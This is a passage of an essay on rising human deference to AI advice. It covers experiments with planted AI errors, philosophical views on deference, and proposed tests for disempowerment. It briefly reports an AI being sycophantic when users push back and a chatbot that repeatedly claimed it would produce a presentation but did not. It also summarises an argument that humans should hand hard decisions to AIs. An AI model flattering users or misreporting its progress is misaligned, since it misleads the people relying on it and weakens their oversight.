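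Feedback doesn't work for everyone, though. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for 30 short tasks and learned after each one whether it had been right. After each task they also estimated how likely it was to be right in future, and 67.3% of the time they left their estimate unchanged. Some of this is sensible, since one more success shouldn't change the mind of someone who already expects success. But some people never changed their estimate, even though they had seen results just as surprising as everyone else had. By the end of a task, their estimates were about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for other people. They may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to record the change.

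### Mistakes that nobody planted

In all the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Jones and colleagues, the researchers told the AI when to be wrong. An AI's natural mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied natural mistakes with 46 physicians in dermatology (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). The physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

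Physicians switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, but they still switched 35.4% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. The gap of about 29 points is roughly double that in the older datasets, so these experts were exercising some judgment.

The physicians' judgment depended heavily on the citations. When they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they adopted 34% of its correct answers and 8% of its wrong ones. When they thought at least one source did, they adopted 77% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Relying on the sources was reasonable, because the AI was right about 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating an answer found a supporting source, and 66% when they didn't. But physicians were much less likely to resist a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it, although only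 23 decisions involved a correct physician and a wrong answer that seemed to have support.

Giving people more information about an AI's advice doesn't necessarily help them judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI. The AI's mistakes were its own, but the researchers chose the cars so that it would be right about 75% of them. Some people saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation of each.

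People who saw only the AI's verdict followed 67.8% of its correct advice and 56.2% of its wrong advice. With all the extra information, people followed 77.4% and 64.6%, so the gap between the two rates barely changed, from about 12 points to 13. Their decisions still improved, from 61.8% to 66.9% correct, because most of the advice they newly accepted was right. They would have done better still by accepting all the advice. The extra information had mostly made people more willing to agree, but a company that tested only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped people think.

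### How far the laboratory results carry over

The planted mistakes were far more common than the mistakes people encounter in everyday use of AI. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, and current models would get nearly all of those puzzles right. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three models stronger than the one in their experiments. All three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

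The harm from following wrong advice depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people follow 80% of wrong answers, they accept 40 wrong answers in every 100 when half of all answers are wrong, but fewer than one when only one in 100 is wrong. People who have found chatbots right nearly every time have a sensible habit of following them, but that habit leads them to accept many wrong answers in an experiment where the AI is often wrong. This is a good reason not to treat these results as an estimate of how much harm chatbots do today.

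This is much weaker evidence that people would notice if a chatbot got worse. When mistakes are rare, people get little practice at spotting them and few reminders to look, so the gap could be smaller in everyday use than in these studies. It could also be larger, because people know more about their own jobs than about billiard balls and have more to lose from a mistake. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, and the conversations in their study lasted little more than a minute on average. An accountant who uses the same system for three years will learn of some of its mistakes when clients complain.

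All of these experiments were short, so they don't show how the gap changes as people get used to a system. Researchers could test this by giving workers occasional wrong advice over many months, at close to the system's real error rate. The hospital pharmacists would be good candidates, provided that someone caught the planted mistakes before they reached a patient.

### Where nobody learns the answer

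The best results in these studies came when people quickly found out whether they were right. Jones and colleagues point out that such quick feedback is rare. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on diet or retirement savings may wait years for a result. Someone who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the chatbot's advice on the application was to blame. Many interpersonal and political questions never get a decisive answer.

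Long-range policy combines these problems. If a government follows an AI's advice on pensions, the results will emerge over 40 years, mixed with the effects of recessions and changes in the birth rate, and nobody will see what the rejected policy would have done. By then the government will probably have replaced the AI several times. People could in principle learn that the original AI was a bad adviser, but too late to rely on it less.

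Researchers can't calculate a follow-rate gap in ethics because there are no agreed answers. They can still test narrower questions, such as whether people notice when an AI gets the facts of a case wrong or contradicts what it said the day before.

When people can't check an AI's answers on one subject, they may judge it by its record on others. If a chatbot has been right about tax, medicine and train times, they may trust it on euthanasia too. The 67% who followed a previously reliable chatbot when it was wrong suggest how strong this effect could be, although the questions in that experiment were all of a similar kind. If a good record on questions with checkable answers makes people defer more on questions without them, feedback on the first kind could make people easier to mislead on the second. That would be harmless if reliability on tax carried over to ethics, but nobody knows whether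 it does.

Without feedback, people can judge an AI's advice only by what they already know and care about. Jones and colleagues found that false claims were at a disadvantage only when people were already confident in their own view, so a population that stops forming views before consulting AI loses the one protection that doesn't depend on feedback. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that preserves this protection. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. In all ten datasets, this produced more accurate decisions than showing people the AI's advice, by about four and a half points on average.

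The procedure needs a second person in a fifth to a half of cases. It works badly when people are hardly better than chance at the task, and it offers less protection when people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. In the ten datasets, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. But people can use the procedure without knowing the right answer. Council members, for example, could write down how they would vote on a warehouse before they open the system's recommendation. They still wouldn't know who was right, but they would know how many of them had changed their minds and could ask each other why.

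## When is deferring to AI justified?

People defer to doctors about medicines and to engineers about whether a bridge will hold, and few of them would be freer if they stopped. A patient who judged every prescription herself would spend years studying pharmacology, still understand it poorly, and probably take some of the wrong medicines. If AI systems become better advisers than doctors and engineers, people have the same reason to defer to them, and rising deference would mostly be good.

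### Better advice than the experts give

In parts of medicine, AI already does better than many doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study published in *Science* in October 2026. The company's diagnostic system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

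These physicians could look things up, which answers part of the objection that *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) raised to Microsoft's previous comparison. In that comparison, the system scored 85.5%, while 21 doctors without access to textbooks or colleagues scored 20%. Reference materials evidently don't close the gap. But a generalist would normally refer a very hard case to a specialist, so the physicians' 36% understates the care that patients get now. The simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients, and a hospital study is planned (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).

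Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The article opens with a patient who has a blood clot in the lungs and is getting worse. The medical team suspects that the medication isn't working. The AI, which has read the records, correctly suspects that the symptoms come from a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart.

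If that patient rejected the AI's suggestion in order to stay in charge of her care, she would keep control of one choice but risk losing control of much that depends on it, such as whether she can work or travel next year. People need accurate beliefs to get what they want, and a good adviser supplies some of them. Even those who worry about deference mostly accept that people can defer and still control their lives. Westlund allows that a very deferential person can govern herself, and Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as disempowerment in itself.

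### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with her own opinion once a better judge has given a verdict. On the preemption view, the verdict replaces her own reasons. Joseph Raz developed this idea for legal and political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Their main argument is that if an adviser has a better track record than she does, adjusting its verdict towards her own opinion will on average make it worse. On the rival total evidence view, the verdict is one more reason, perhaps a very strong one, which she weighs along with the rest.

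In practice the two views often recommend the same thing. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions on drug side effects correctly, a patient answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI is right and the patient is wrong in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases, while the patient is right and the AI is wrong in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. So when they disagree, the AI is right six times out of seven. A patient who weighed everything correctly would side with the AI every time, as preemption recommends.

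The views lead to different conclusions when she has unusually good evidence about a particular case. Perhaps she remembers having the rash before she took the drug, and people with evidence that good are right 95% of the time. The AI alone is then right in 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of such cases, and she alone is right in 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5%. She should keep her own judgment, whereas under strict preemption she would drop it.

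This advantage depends on her ability to recognise those cases. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, only 55% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were right. If we use 55% in the same calculation, the AI is right in 88% of disagreements, so a patient who overruled it whenever she felt sure would do worse than one who never overruled it. The experiments used general-knowledge questions, though, and people may be better judges of what they know about their own bodies.

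Lange grants that the track-record argument looks especially strong for AI, since some systems are very accurate and don't get tired. He still rejects preemption because he thinks three standard objections to it are more serious when the authority is a machine.

Deferring to AI carries three risks. First, an authority can miss something a layperson knows. A user who has seen an AI succeed repeatedly may assume it has already considered her reasons, and so never mention them. Second, people who have handed over their judgment to a misguided community find it hard to leave. AI systems may also select what people read, and they don't show the hesitation that can reveal when a human expert is struggling. Third, a person who discards her own reasons and receives only a verdict has no reasons left, so a doctor who deferred this way could repeat a diagnosis but couldn't defend it.

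The last two objections apply most clearly to systems that give an answer without reasons. Chatbots now explain their answers at length and often express doubt. But the reasons they give may not be what produced the answer, and a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation.

### Can a layperson weigh an opaque verdict?

A patient who doesn't know how an AI reached its diagnosis can't say whether it should count for three times as much as her own hunch or thirty. Lange's rule asks less of her than the name "total evidence" suggests. By default, she defers to a system that has proved better than she is in its field. She holds back in four situations:

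- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This rule is closer to preemption with exceptions than to weighing. If none of the four exceptions applies, she defers regardless of her other reasons. That makes the rule more practical for laypeople, because they can apply it without understanding the verdict.

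A patient can't discover a system's error rate from her own conversations with it, so the first two checks depend on someone else testing the system and publishing the results. She can get a second opinion from another AI for almost nothing, but if the two systems were trained on similar material, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

The patient is best suited to the fourth check because she knows her own history. Lange suggests she can give the AI her reasons and ask it to reconsider. But she must first realise that something is missing, and AI advice can make that less likely. Marcoccia and colleagues penalised wrong answers and reminded people of the penalty before every question. People with access to faulty AI advice still got only 16% right, compared with 27% for people without it. The AI must also reconsider on the merits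 of her reasons. Anthropic found that Claude was excessively agreeable twice as often when people pushed back, so an AI may simply repeat a patient's opinion back to her as if an expert had approved it.

Lange concludes that few current AI systems qualify for this kind of deference. A system must be accurate over a long period, have continuing reliability checks, and give users a way to notice when an exception applies. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close. Microsoft's system is impressively accurate in simulations but doesn't yet have the track record in hospitals he would want.

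For many people, however, the alternative to a chatbot is no adviser. Lange treats authority as relative to the person who defers, so a system can be an authority for a parent whose child has a fever at three in the morning, even if a paediatrician would find it mediocre. His standards are a good guide for a hospital choosing software, but they seem too strict for the parent, who can't wait for a published audit before deciding.

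Raz offers a way to keep much of both views. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that accepting an authority restricts what people act on but doesn't stop them from thinking about the merits of the case. A councillor could write down and keep her own assessment of a warehouse, but vote with the planning system because its record is better than hers. She would benefit from the system's accuracy now and still have her own reasons if its advice later got worse. Writing the assessment takes much of the time the system was supposed to save, so a council would probably do this for only some decisions.

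### Moral advice

Much apparent moral deference is deference about facts. Someone who stops eating octopus because an AI says octopuses feel pain already thought causing pain was wrong. Philosophers are more suspicious of pure moral deference, in which a person who already has the relevant facts accepts a moral judgment because someone else made it.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this, but says she doesn't understand why it is wrong. For Hills, moral understanding is a set of abilities, including explaining the reasons in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion when the facts change. She argues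 that people need it to justify themselves to others and to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

If a guest asked Eleanor about oysters, she would have to go back to her friend. With an AI on her phone, she could get an answer immediately, and her lack of understanding might never show. That lack of understanding would matter if the AI's moral advice got worse, because she would have no way to notice.

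Hills's argument doesn't count against using an AI to gain understanding. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue in *Rage Against the Authority Machines* that AI advisers can improve people's moral motivation by inspiring them to act well, but not by merely telling them what to do. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) likewise warns that people's moral abilities may waste away if AI makes their moral decisions for them. But an adviser that only helps people follow principles they already hold can't improve those principles much, and some people's principles are terrible. An adviser that corrects their principles needs a moral view of its own, which someone has to choose.

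Reasons can also persuade without producing understanding. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, an AI's reasons swayed people even though all its answers contradicted generally accepted moral norms. Hills's account suggests that asking people to apply the reasons to a new case on their own would test their understanding better than checking whether they agree.

David Enoch defends pure moral deference in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). His central example is a man who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and later concludes that he was wrong, while a friend with the same information has judged more accurately. Enoch thinks the man should defer to his friend about the next war, because relying on his own judgment would make him more likely to support something terrible, and other people would bear the consequences.

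The argument for deferring is powerful when the difference in error rates is clear. Suppose a hospital manager must decide which patients get scarce treatment, and would wrong someone in 30 of every 100 decisions on her own but in only 10 if she followed an adviser. If she declines the advice to develop her moral understanding, she will wrong someone in 20 more of every 100 decisions. Enoch doesn't deny that understanding is valuable, but he thinks avoiding serious wrongs to others usually matters more. Hills could reply that the manager will face thousands of later decisions, some without an adviser, and will need the practice. That is a reason to train her on past cases, where her mistakes harm nobody.

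The harder problem is how the manager could know the two error rates. Enoch's example works because the man can look back at past wars and see, by his own judgment, that his friend was right. Someone could assess an AI's moral advice in the same way, but only if she still had enough moral judgment of her own. If the AI has also shaped the values she judges by, her later agreement is little evidence that its advice was right. So Enoch's argument for deferring depends on people keeping some of the understanding that Hills wants them to have.

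Cosmos Institute sets out a related case for moral deference. Engineers use failure rates and insurers use statistics instead of hunches, and on this argument an AI could take the same impartial approach to morality, without fatigue or emotional distortion. The comparison fails because engineers know which bridges fell down, and nobody has a similar record for moral decisions.

Other writers would go further. *AI as IA* (2025) describes a proposal by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for an AI moral adviser better informed than any human expert. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that people should hand difficult decisions to philosophically reflective AIs during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself. It argues that such AIs would be more likely to answer important moral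 questions correctly and less likely to cause a moral catastrophe. It also addresses the worry that this would disenfranchise humans, arguing that the default path would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously.

Enoch's argument also applies to a whole civilisation, where checking the adviser is harder. If one person defers to a friend who is wrong about a war, other citizens can still object, but if everyone defers to AIs with the same moral flaw, nobody outside is left to notice it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that the ethical assumptions in such systems are usually unstated. It cites a finding that newer versions of ChatGPT tended to give utilitarian answers, which judge acts by their total benefit, and warns that this may guide users' judgment without their awareness. Temporary deference would be easier to defend if people could end it and could still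 tell when they should.

People may also be less easily swayed by AI than these worries imply. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, found that most of those who took a robot's moral advice soon went back to a rule-based position. According to the paper, cadets could trust an adviser's reasoning and knowledge without being willing to endorse its values.

### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

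Unlike Eleanor, Enoch's manager decides for other people. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) carries the abstract of an essay by the law professor Thomas A. Smith that builds on this difference. Smith considers advice that is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgment. Someone who runs her own affairs can decide how much she values taking part in the decision, but a judge lacks that freedom because the person in court has a claim to a decision by an official who answers for it. Smith concludes that a judge may use a machine's analysis but must adopt it as her own, which takes more than signing it.

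Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that when judges, doctors or citizens who owe someone a decision leave it to AI, they risk degrading that person's dignity and their own, even if the AI always reaches the conclusion that human experts would. A defendant might reasonably disagree, and many would accept the loss of dignity if the AI convicted fewer innocent people. Her argument is most convincing where AI and humans are about equally accurate, or where there is no agreed standard of accuracy, as in much of sentencing.

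In *New open-access article*, Mühlhoff (2026) summarises a paper on when delegating to chatbots becomes "moral abdication". He classifies uses by how much judgment people delegate and how much control they keep over the knowledge behind that judgment. For example, two teachers might both paste an essay into a chatbot. One has read the essay and set the marking criteria, and wants help wording her comments. The other asks for a grade. Only the first teacher could explain the grade to an unhappy student. Mühlhoff holds that people should use these systems only as tools, while keeping independent judgment and the ability to justify their decisions.

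A rule that people should defer only when they understand the reasons for the advice would fault a patient who takes the pills her doctor recommends without knowing how they work. The rule makes more sense for teachers, judges and councillors, whose job is to make judgments and answer for the results. Rising deference to AI may therefore be legitimate among people making private decisions about diet and tax but not among officials doing their jobs, even if both groups get equally good advice.

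Individually sound decisions to defer can also add up to a bad result. Smith worries that repeated deference over a career may erode the abilities that human control depends on, especially in institutions that require a justification only from people who depart from the machine's recommendation. In the town council, only the councillor who opposed the warehouse had to defend herself. Kant blamed this kind of dependence on laziness and cowardice, but Smith thinks his diagnosis fails here because each decision to defer was sound. Urging people to be braver won't help, but councils and courts could require reasons from those who follow a recommendation as well as from those who reject it.

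Smith expects the benefits of preserving human judgment to become harder to measure as machines improve. He also warns that a system that prepares the file can determine which questions officials consider at all, and that a review of outcomes can't detect this. If the planning system's summary omits the footpath, a councillor could read every word, reason carefully and still decide nothing about the path.

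### Using AI to question experts and officials

AI may also help people challenge professional judgment. TechSpot's *AI is driving an "expertise recession" as people increasingly question professional credentials* (2026) reports a poll of 15,428 people in which 53% said they used AI to check a professional's explanation before deciding whether they agreed. Among those under 35, 70% said AI had made it easier to challenge what a professional told them, compared with 49% of those aged 45 or over. The poll comes from Use.AI, an AI company with an interest in the result, and the article doesn't describe how the company chose its respondents.

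*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence. Between April and July 2025, the researchers used video diaries and long interviews in homes and offices to study 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. Participants often felt more able to shape their lives. One parent in Singapore had known nothing about autism services and now used AI to test whether her son's clinicians were "worth their expertise". An American business owner said AI had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. This was a very demanding form of contestation, because the authority she challenged had a strong hold on her.

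These are people's own accounts, and Google, which sells a chatbot, paid for the research. Beacock and colleagues also recruited daily users, which left out people who had tried AI and found it useless. The researchers warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may weaken skills that people will need later.

Even if the gains are real, people may have moved their deference from doctors to chatbots. In the Use.AI poll, 46% said that professional credentials now carry less weight. Whether that makes people less deferential overall depends on whether they also question the chatbot. Participants in the ethnography often knew that it made mistakes, but this rarely changed how much they used it. The business owner kept using her chatbot even after it repeatedly said it would make a presentation for investors and then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. Continuing to use a flawed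 tool can be sensible when it is useful overall. Participants who doubted their own judgment were often more deferential, and one kept revising her work emails because she believed that anything ChatGPT wrote was better than her own writing.

Participants also reported fewer improvements in dealing with institutions, where contesting decisions matters most for society, than in tasks, thinking, emotions or relationships. They generally didn't feel better able to influence government, the labour market or AI itself. A German actor spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. AI can help a resident write a much better objection to a warehouse, but it won't give her a vote on the council. If every resident sends an objection, the council may use AI to summarise them, and that system will then influence which ones councillors hear about.

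AI can help people challenge authorities, which is a serious counterexample to any general claim that using AI disempowers people. It is a weaker answer to the worry about deference, because someone can use AI to challenge every other authority and still defer to AI.

### Would less independence be a loss?

Kant and Mill wrote in a European tradition that prized thinking for oneself. Many other societies have put more weight on deference to elders, teachers or custom, and it would be absurd to call everyone in them disempowered. People who came to prize individual judgment less might just be exchanging one respectable way of life for another. Beacock and colleagues give this objection some support, because they follow anthropologists who treat agency as dependent on a person's relationships and institutions, rather than as an inner capacity that is the same everywhere.

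The objection is right that a decline in individualism isn't automatically a loss. But losing a value can matter even if it is culturally contingent. Opposition to slavery is also a product of particular histories, and a society that lost it would have lost something important. Concern about who makes decisions also extends beyond the West. Most of the Collective Intelligence Project's participants, who came from 69 countries, wanted AI never to decide the rules everyone lives under.

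The argument about disempowerment depends on people being able to notice and reverse bad changes, not on individual independence being valuable for its own sake. Societies can make this possible in different ways. The *Classic of Filial Piety*, an ancient Chinese text, places obedience to parents among the highest virtues. Yet when a disciple asks whether a son need only obey his father, Confucius rebukes him and says that a father needs a son who will argue with him when he is about to do wrong, as a ruler needs such ministers. Chinese dynasties later maintained a censorate, whose members had a duty to criticise officials and even the emperor. In such a system, a person objects because her role requires it, and she may think of herself as loyal rather than independent.

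A society where most people defer to AI can therefore still contest bad changes collectively. A few people who check carefully may be enough, as long as they don't all consult the same AI system before forming a view. But noticing a bad change is not enough, because people who object to it can be punished. Hai Rui, an official who criticised the Jiajing Emperor in the 1560s, was imprisoned and freed only after the emperor died.

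The son and the minister in the Confucian example also defer to other people, and everyone accepts that people can be wrong and that another person may be fit to tell them so. Deference to AI could remove that acceptance. Someone who thinks "I'm not the right person to judge this" can still support a planning officer, an auditor or a court that judges on her behalf. If she thinks that no human is fit to question the AI, she has no reason to support any of them. The first attitude is compatible with many ways of life that people have found good, but under the second, even very talented checkers would find nobody willing to act on their findings.

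Surveys that ask people only whether they trust their own judgment would miss whether they still want competent humans to check AI systems and still listen to those humans. If they do, a fall in self-reliance would be much less worrying. For example, residents who don't want to study planning files can stay in charge of their town's future if they pay someone to do it and take her seriously when she disagrees with the AI system.

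## What evidence would separate disempowerment from reasonable reliance?

People may also defer to AI more because they have found a better adviser, so testing whether rising deference is a sign of disempowerment requires specifying what else would be true of people who were losing influence. If deference to AI has risen in a population over several years, five tests would help distinguish disempowerment from reasonable reliance.

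| Test | Measure | Result pointing to disempowerment | Result pointing to reasonable reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does deference still track reliability?** | The follow-rate gap, using planted mistakes | People follow wrong advice almost as often as correct advice | People follow much less of the wrong advice, and defer less if the AI gets worse |
| **Can people still judge without the AI?** | How accurately they assess cases during periods without AI, compared with their own earlier accuracy | Accuracy falls well below where it started | Accuracy holds up, or falls only at tasks nobody needs in order to check the AI |
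| **Do they still want, and use, the power to overrule it?** | What they do when they think a recommendation is wrong | They keep quiet, or object and nothing changes | They seldom overrule the AI, but do so when they see a mistake |
| **Can they leave at a bearable cost?** | The payment they would want for giving it up alone, and for everyone giving it up together | They can't manage alone, but would prefer that nobody had it | They would miss it, but have a workable alternative |
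| **Do they endorse the change when shown how it came about?** | Their verdict after seeing a record of how their habits changed | They reject the change, or can't say why they accept it | They accept it for reasons they can defend |

Each of these measures can mislead.

### Planting mistakes

The first test depends on planting mistakes that are hard to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that caused no obvious failure. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it. Many had checked the work, so asking them whether they did would have revealed little.

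The main complication is that people are worse at spotting rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this prevalence effect among people looking for abnormal cells in blood images. When few images contain such cells, people answer "no" more readily and miss more of those present. So as an AI's mistakes become rarer, people may catch a smaller share of them even if they are no more deferential than before. Extra reviewers help less than one might expect, because reviewers who see the same low rate of mistakes tend to miss the same ones.

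Airport X-ray machines project pictures of weapons onto images of real bags and record whether the security officer notices. This also shows officers more threats and gives them feedback they would otherwise lack, which may keep them alert. Planted mistakes could likewise make a tested population look more vigilant than people who aren't being tested. Researchers could estimate this effect by showing randomly chosen groups planted mistakes at different rates.

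### Taking the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for testing people without AI. In the first experiment, everyone worked through twelve fraction problems, and some people had help from an AI assistant that had the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used the assistant skipped more of these problems than the others did and solved fewer of them (57% compared with 74%).

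Part of that difference came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this screen by asking the AI. In a second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took beforehand without AI. The gap shrank to six points (71% and 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

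Even a well-designed test of this kind can mislead if it measures whether people can do the AI's work, since they only need to be able to assess it. During the periods without AI, people should therefore assess cases and advice, and these periods should last long enough for them to get over the initial disruption. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the assistant, so some of the loss might have been temporary.

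### Doubts that people keep to themselves

Researchers could learn more than the override rate shows by asking people to privately mark each recommendation they think is mistaken, then checking which of those they overrule. Suppose two hospitals each receive 100 wrong recommendations, and staff at each overrule 18. Staff had privately doubted 60 at the first hospital but only 20 at the second. The second hospital's staff fail to spot most of the mistakes, and better training might help them. The first hospital's staff spot most of the mistakes but let most of those stand, so they need protection from blame or a manager who listens.

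People might also be able to overrule the AI in single cases, and do so, but have no power over the system itself. A doctor who can reject any one diagnosis may have no say in whether the hospital keeps the software. So this test should include a drill in which staff submit a well-founded complaint about the system as a whole, and researchers record who answers it, how long that takes and whether anything changes.

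### The price of leaving

If people would want a lot of money to give something up, that usually shows it is useful to them. People with poor eyesight would want a lot of money to go without glasses, but few people would say that relying on glasses disempowers them.

Economists have found a way to distinguish products people value from products they feel trapped into using. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments about social media with college students, with real money at stake. According to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026), students on average valued four weeks of TikTok at $55 if everyone else kept using it. But if the whole campus would lose access, current users valued it at minus $24, meaning they would pay for that to happen. The most common reason they gave for using a product they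 wished didn't exist was fear of missing out.

AI could become a trap of this kind. A student might dislike getting her opinions from a chatbot but do it because her classmates' essays now sound so polished. *Non-User Externalities* (Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues) reports survey evidence from 25 product markets that products commonly harm people who don't use them, which pressures those people to join in. If people would pay for everyone to stop deferring to AI but would be worse off stopping alone, they have lost some control over how they live, even if each of them seems to use it willingly.

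Existing figures for AI cover only people giving it up individually. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and found at least 2,895 who would accept $40 a week to stop using AI. Programmers seem more reluctant to stop. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid experienced developers $50 an hour to do tasks of their own choosing, on the condition that a random draw would forbid AI on about half of them. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared the old way of working to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Giving up AI would be a real loss for these developers, but that could be because AI is good for them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably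 made people choosier.

### People who endorse deferring

To run the last test, researchers would show people how their habits had changed. A councillor might learn that she opened 90% of planning files five years ago and opens 15% now, that the drop began when the software started showing its summary first, and that she has overruled the software twice. The researchers would then ask whether she is content with this change and why. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a paper on emotional support from AI, suggests what a good answer would include. It argues that people can rely on AI and keep their autonomy if they chose the guidance, direct the collaboration by their own goals and evaluate the output before adopting it.

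Unlike the others, this test has the flaw that people who defer may endorse deferring, because the values they would use to judge the change have themselves changed. A councillor who no longer thinks that judging planning applications is her role will see nothing wrong in the record. Sharma and colleagues rated some conversations as potentially disempowering, and users approved of these more than average, which raises the same difficulty.

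Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people at the start which changes they would accept, then comparing those answers with what happens. They can also show the same record to people who haven't yet used the system, or ask users again after some weeks without it. They should note whether people consult an AI before answering. None of this is decisive, since people's earlier values weren't necessarily wiser. Many nineteenth-century voters would have been appalled by changes that almost everyone now welcomes. So if people reject the change once they see how it happened, that is strong evidence of a problem, but their endorsement is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

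### A study that could run the tests

Most of these measures need repeated observations of the same people. Suppose researchers recruit 6,000 people in 60 towns whose councils are about to adopt the same AI adviser, and follow them for five years. Nobody has the adviser in the first year, which provides a baseline. The researchers randomly assign 20 towns to get it at the start of the second year, 20 at the start of the third and 20 at the start of the fourth.

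The staggered start helps to show cause. If people in the early towns become worse at spotting bad advice during the second and third years while people in the last 20 towns don't, the adviser is probably responsible, because a scandal or a recession would affect all 60 towns. The draw has to assign whole towns rather than individuals, because neighbours share a council and its habits. From the fourth year on, every town has the adviser, so researchers can compare only longer use with shorter use. The study will miss any damage that takes ten years to appear.

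Everyone would receive about ten planted mistakes a year, with a supervisor ready to stop any that could do harm. Ten is too few to tell much about one person, because someone who catches half of such mistakes on average could easily catch three one year and seven the next by luck. But averages across thousands of people would be fairly precise.

A staggered start works for a new system, but most people already use chatbots. Zhao and colleagues point out that with fewer non-users left, it is harder to study AI by introducing people to it, and they recommend temporarily taking it away from existing users. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group, by about 0.18 standard deviations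 on each measure. Neither difference had been significant when the break ended, and only 442 people answered the later survey.

People reported how competent they felt, but nobody tested whether their judgment had improved. Still, the result suggests that a period without AI may change people as well as measure them, so only a random half of the panel should have one each year. Researchers would also have to plan for people who break the rules or drop out. Among those who finished the main study, 81% of the two-week group kept to the rules, compared with 92% of the one-day group. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26% against 14%), perhaps because its bonus was under $6 and the other group's was $80. The people who depend most on AI may refuse to take part, as some of METR's developers did.

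The group without AI should also do the same tasks as everyone else. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, that group only filled in surveys at the start and end. Comparing it with the other groups would mix the effect of AI with the effect of spending twelve sessions thinking about a personal problem. Researchers would also need to test unaided judgment every year. De Jong notes that the longer studies so far have examined whether people rely on AI appropriately over time, which doesn't show whether they can still reason independently.

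### Why comparing heavy and light users isn't enough

A single survey comparing heavy and light users couldn't show whether AI use caused the differences between them, though it would be much cheaper. People choose how much to use AI, and the two groups may have differed before they started using it.

Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how large this distortion can be. Among people offered the assistant, those who used it solved about 68% of the final problems, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. This comparison suggests that AI lowered its users' scores by 21 points, but the randomized comparison between people who were and weren't offered the assistant shows a drop of six. The 89% is imprecise because only 37 people declined to use the assistant, but they also did better than the group who were never offered it, who solved 77%. They were probably more able or more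 determined to begin with, although this didn't show in their scores on the easy opening test.

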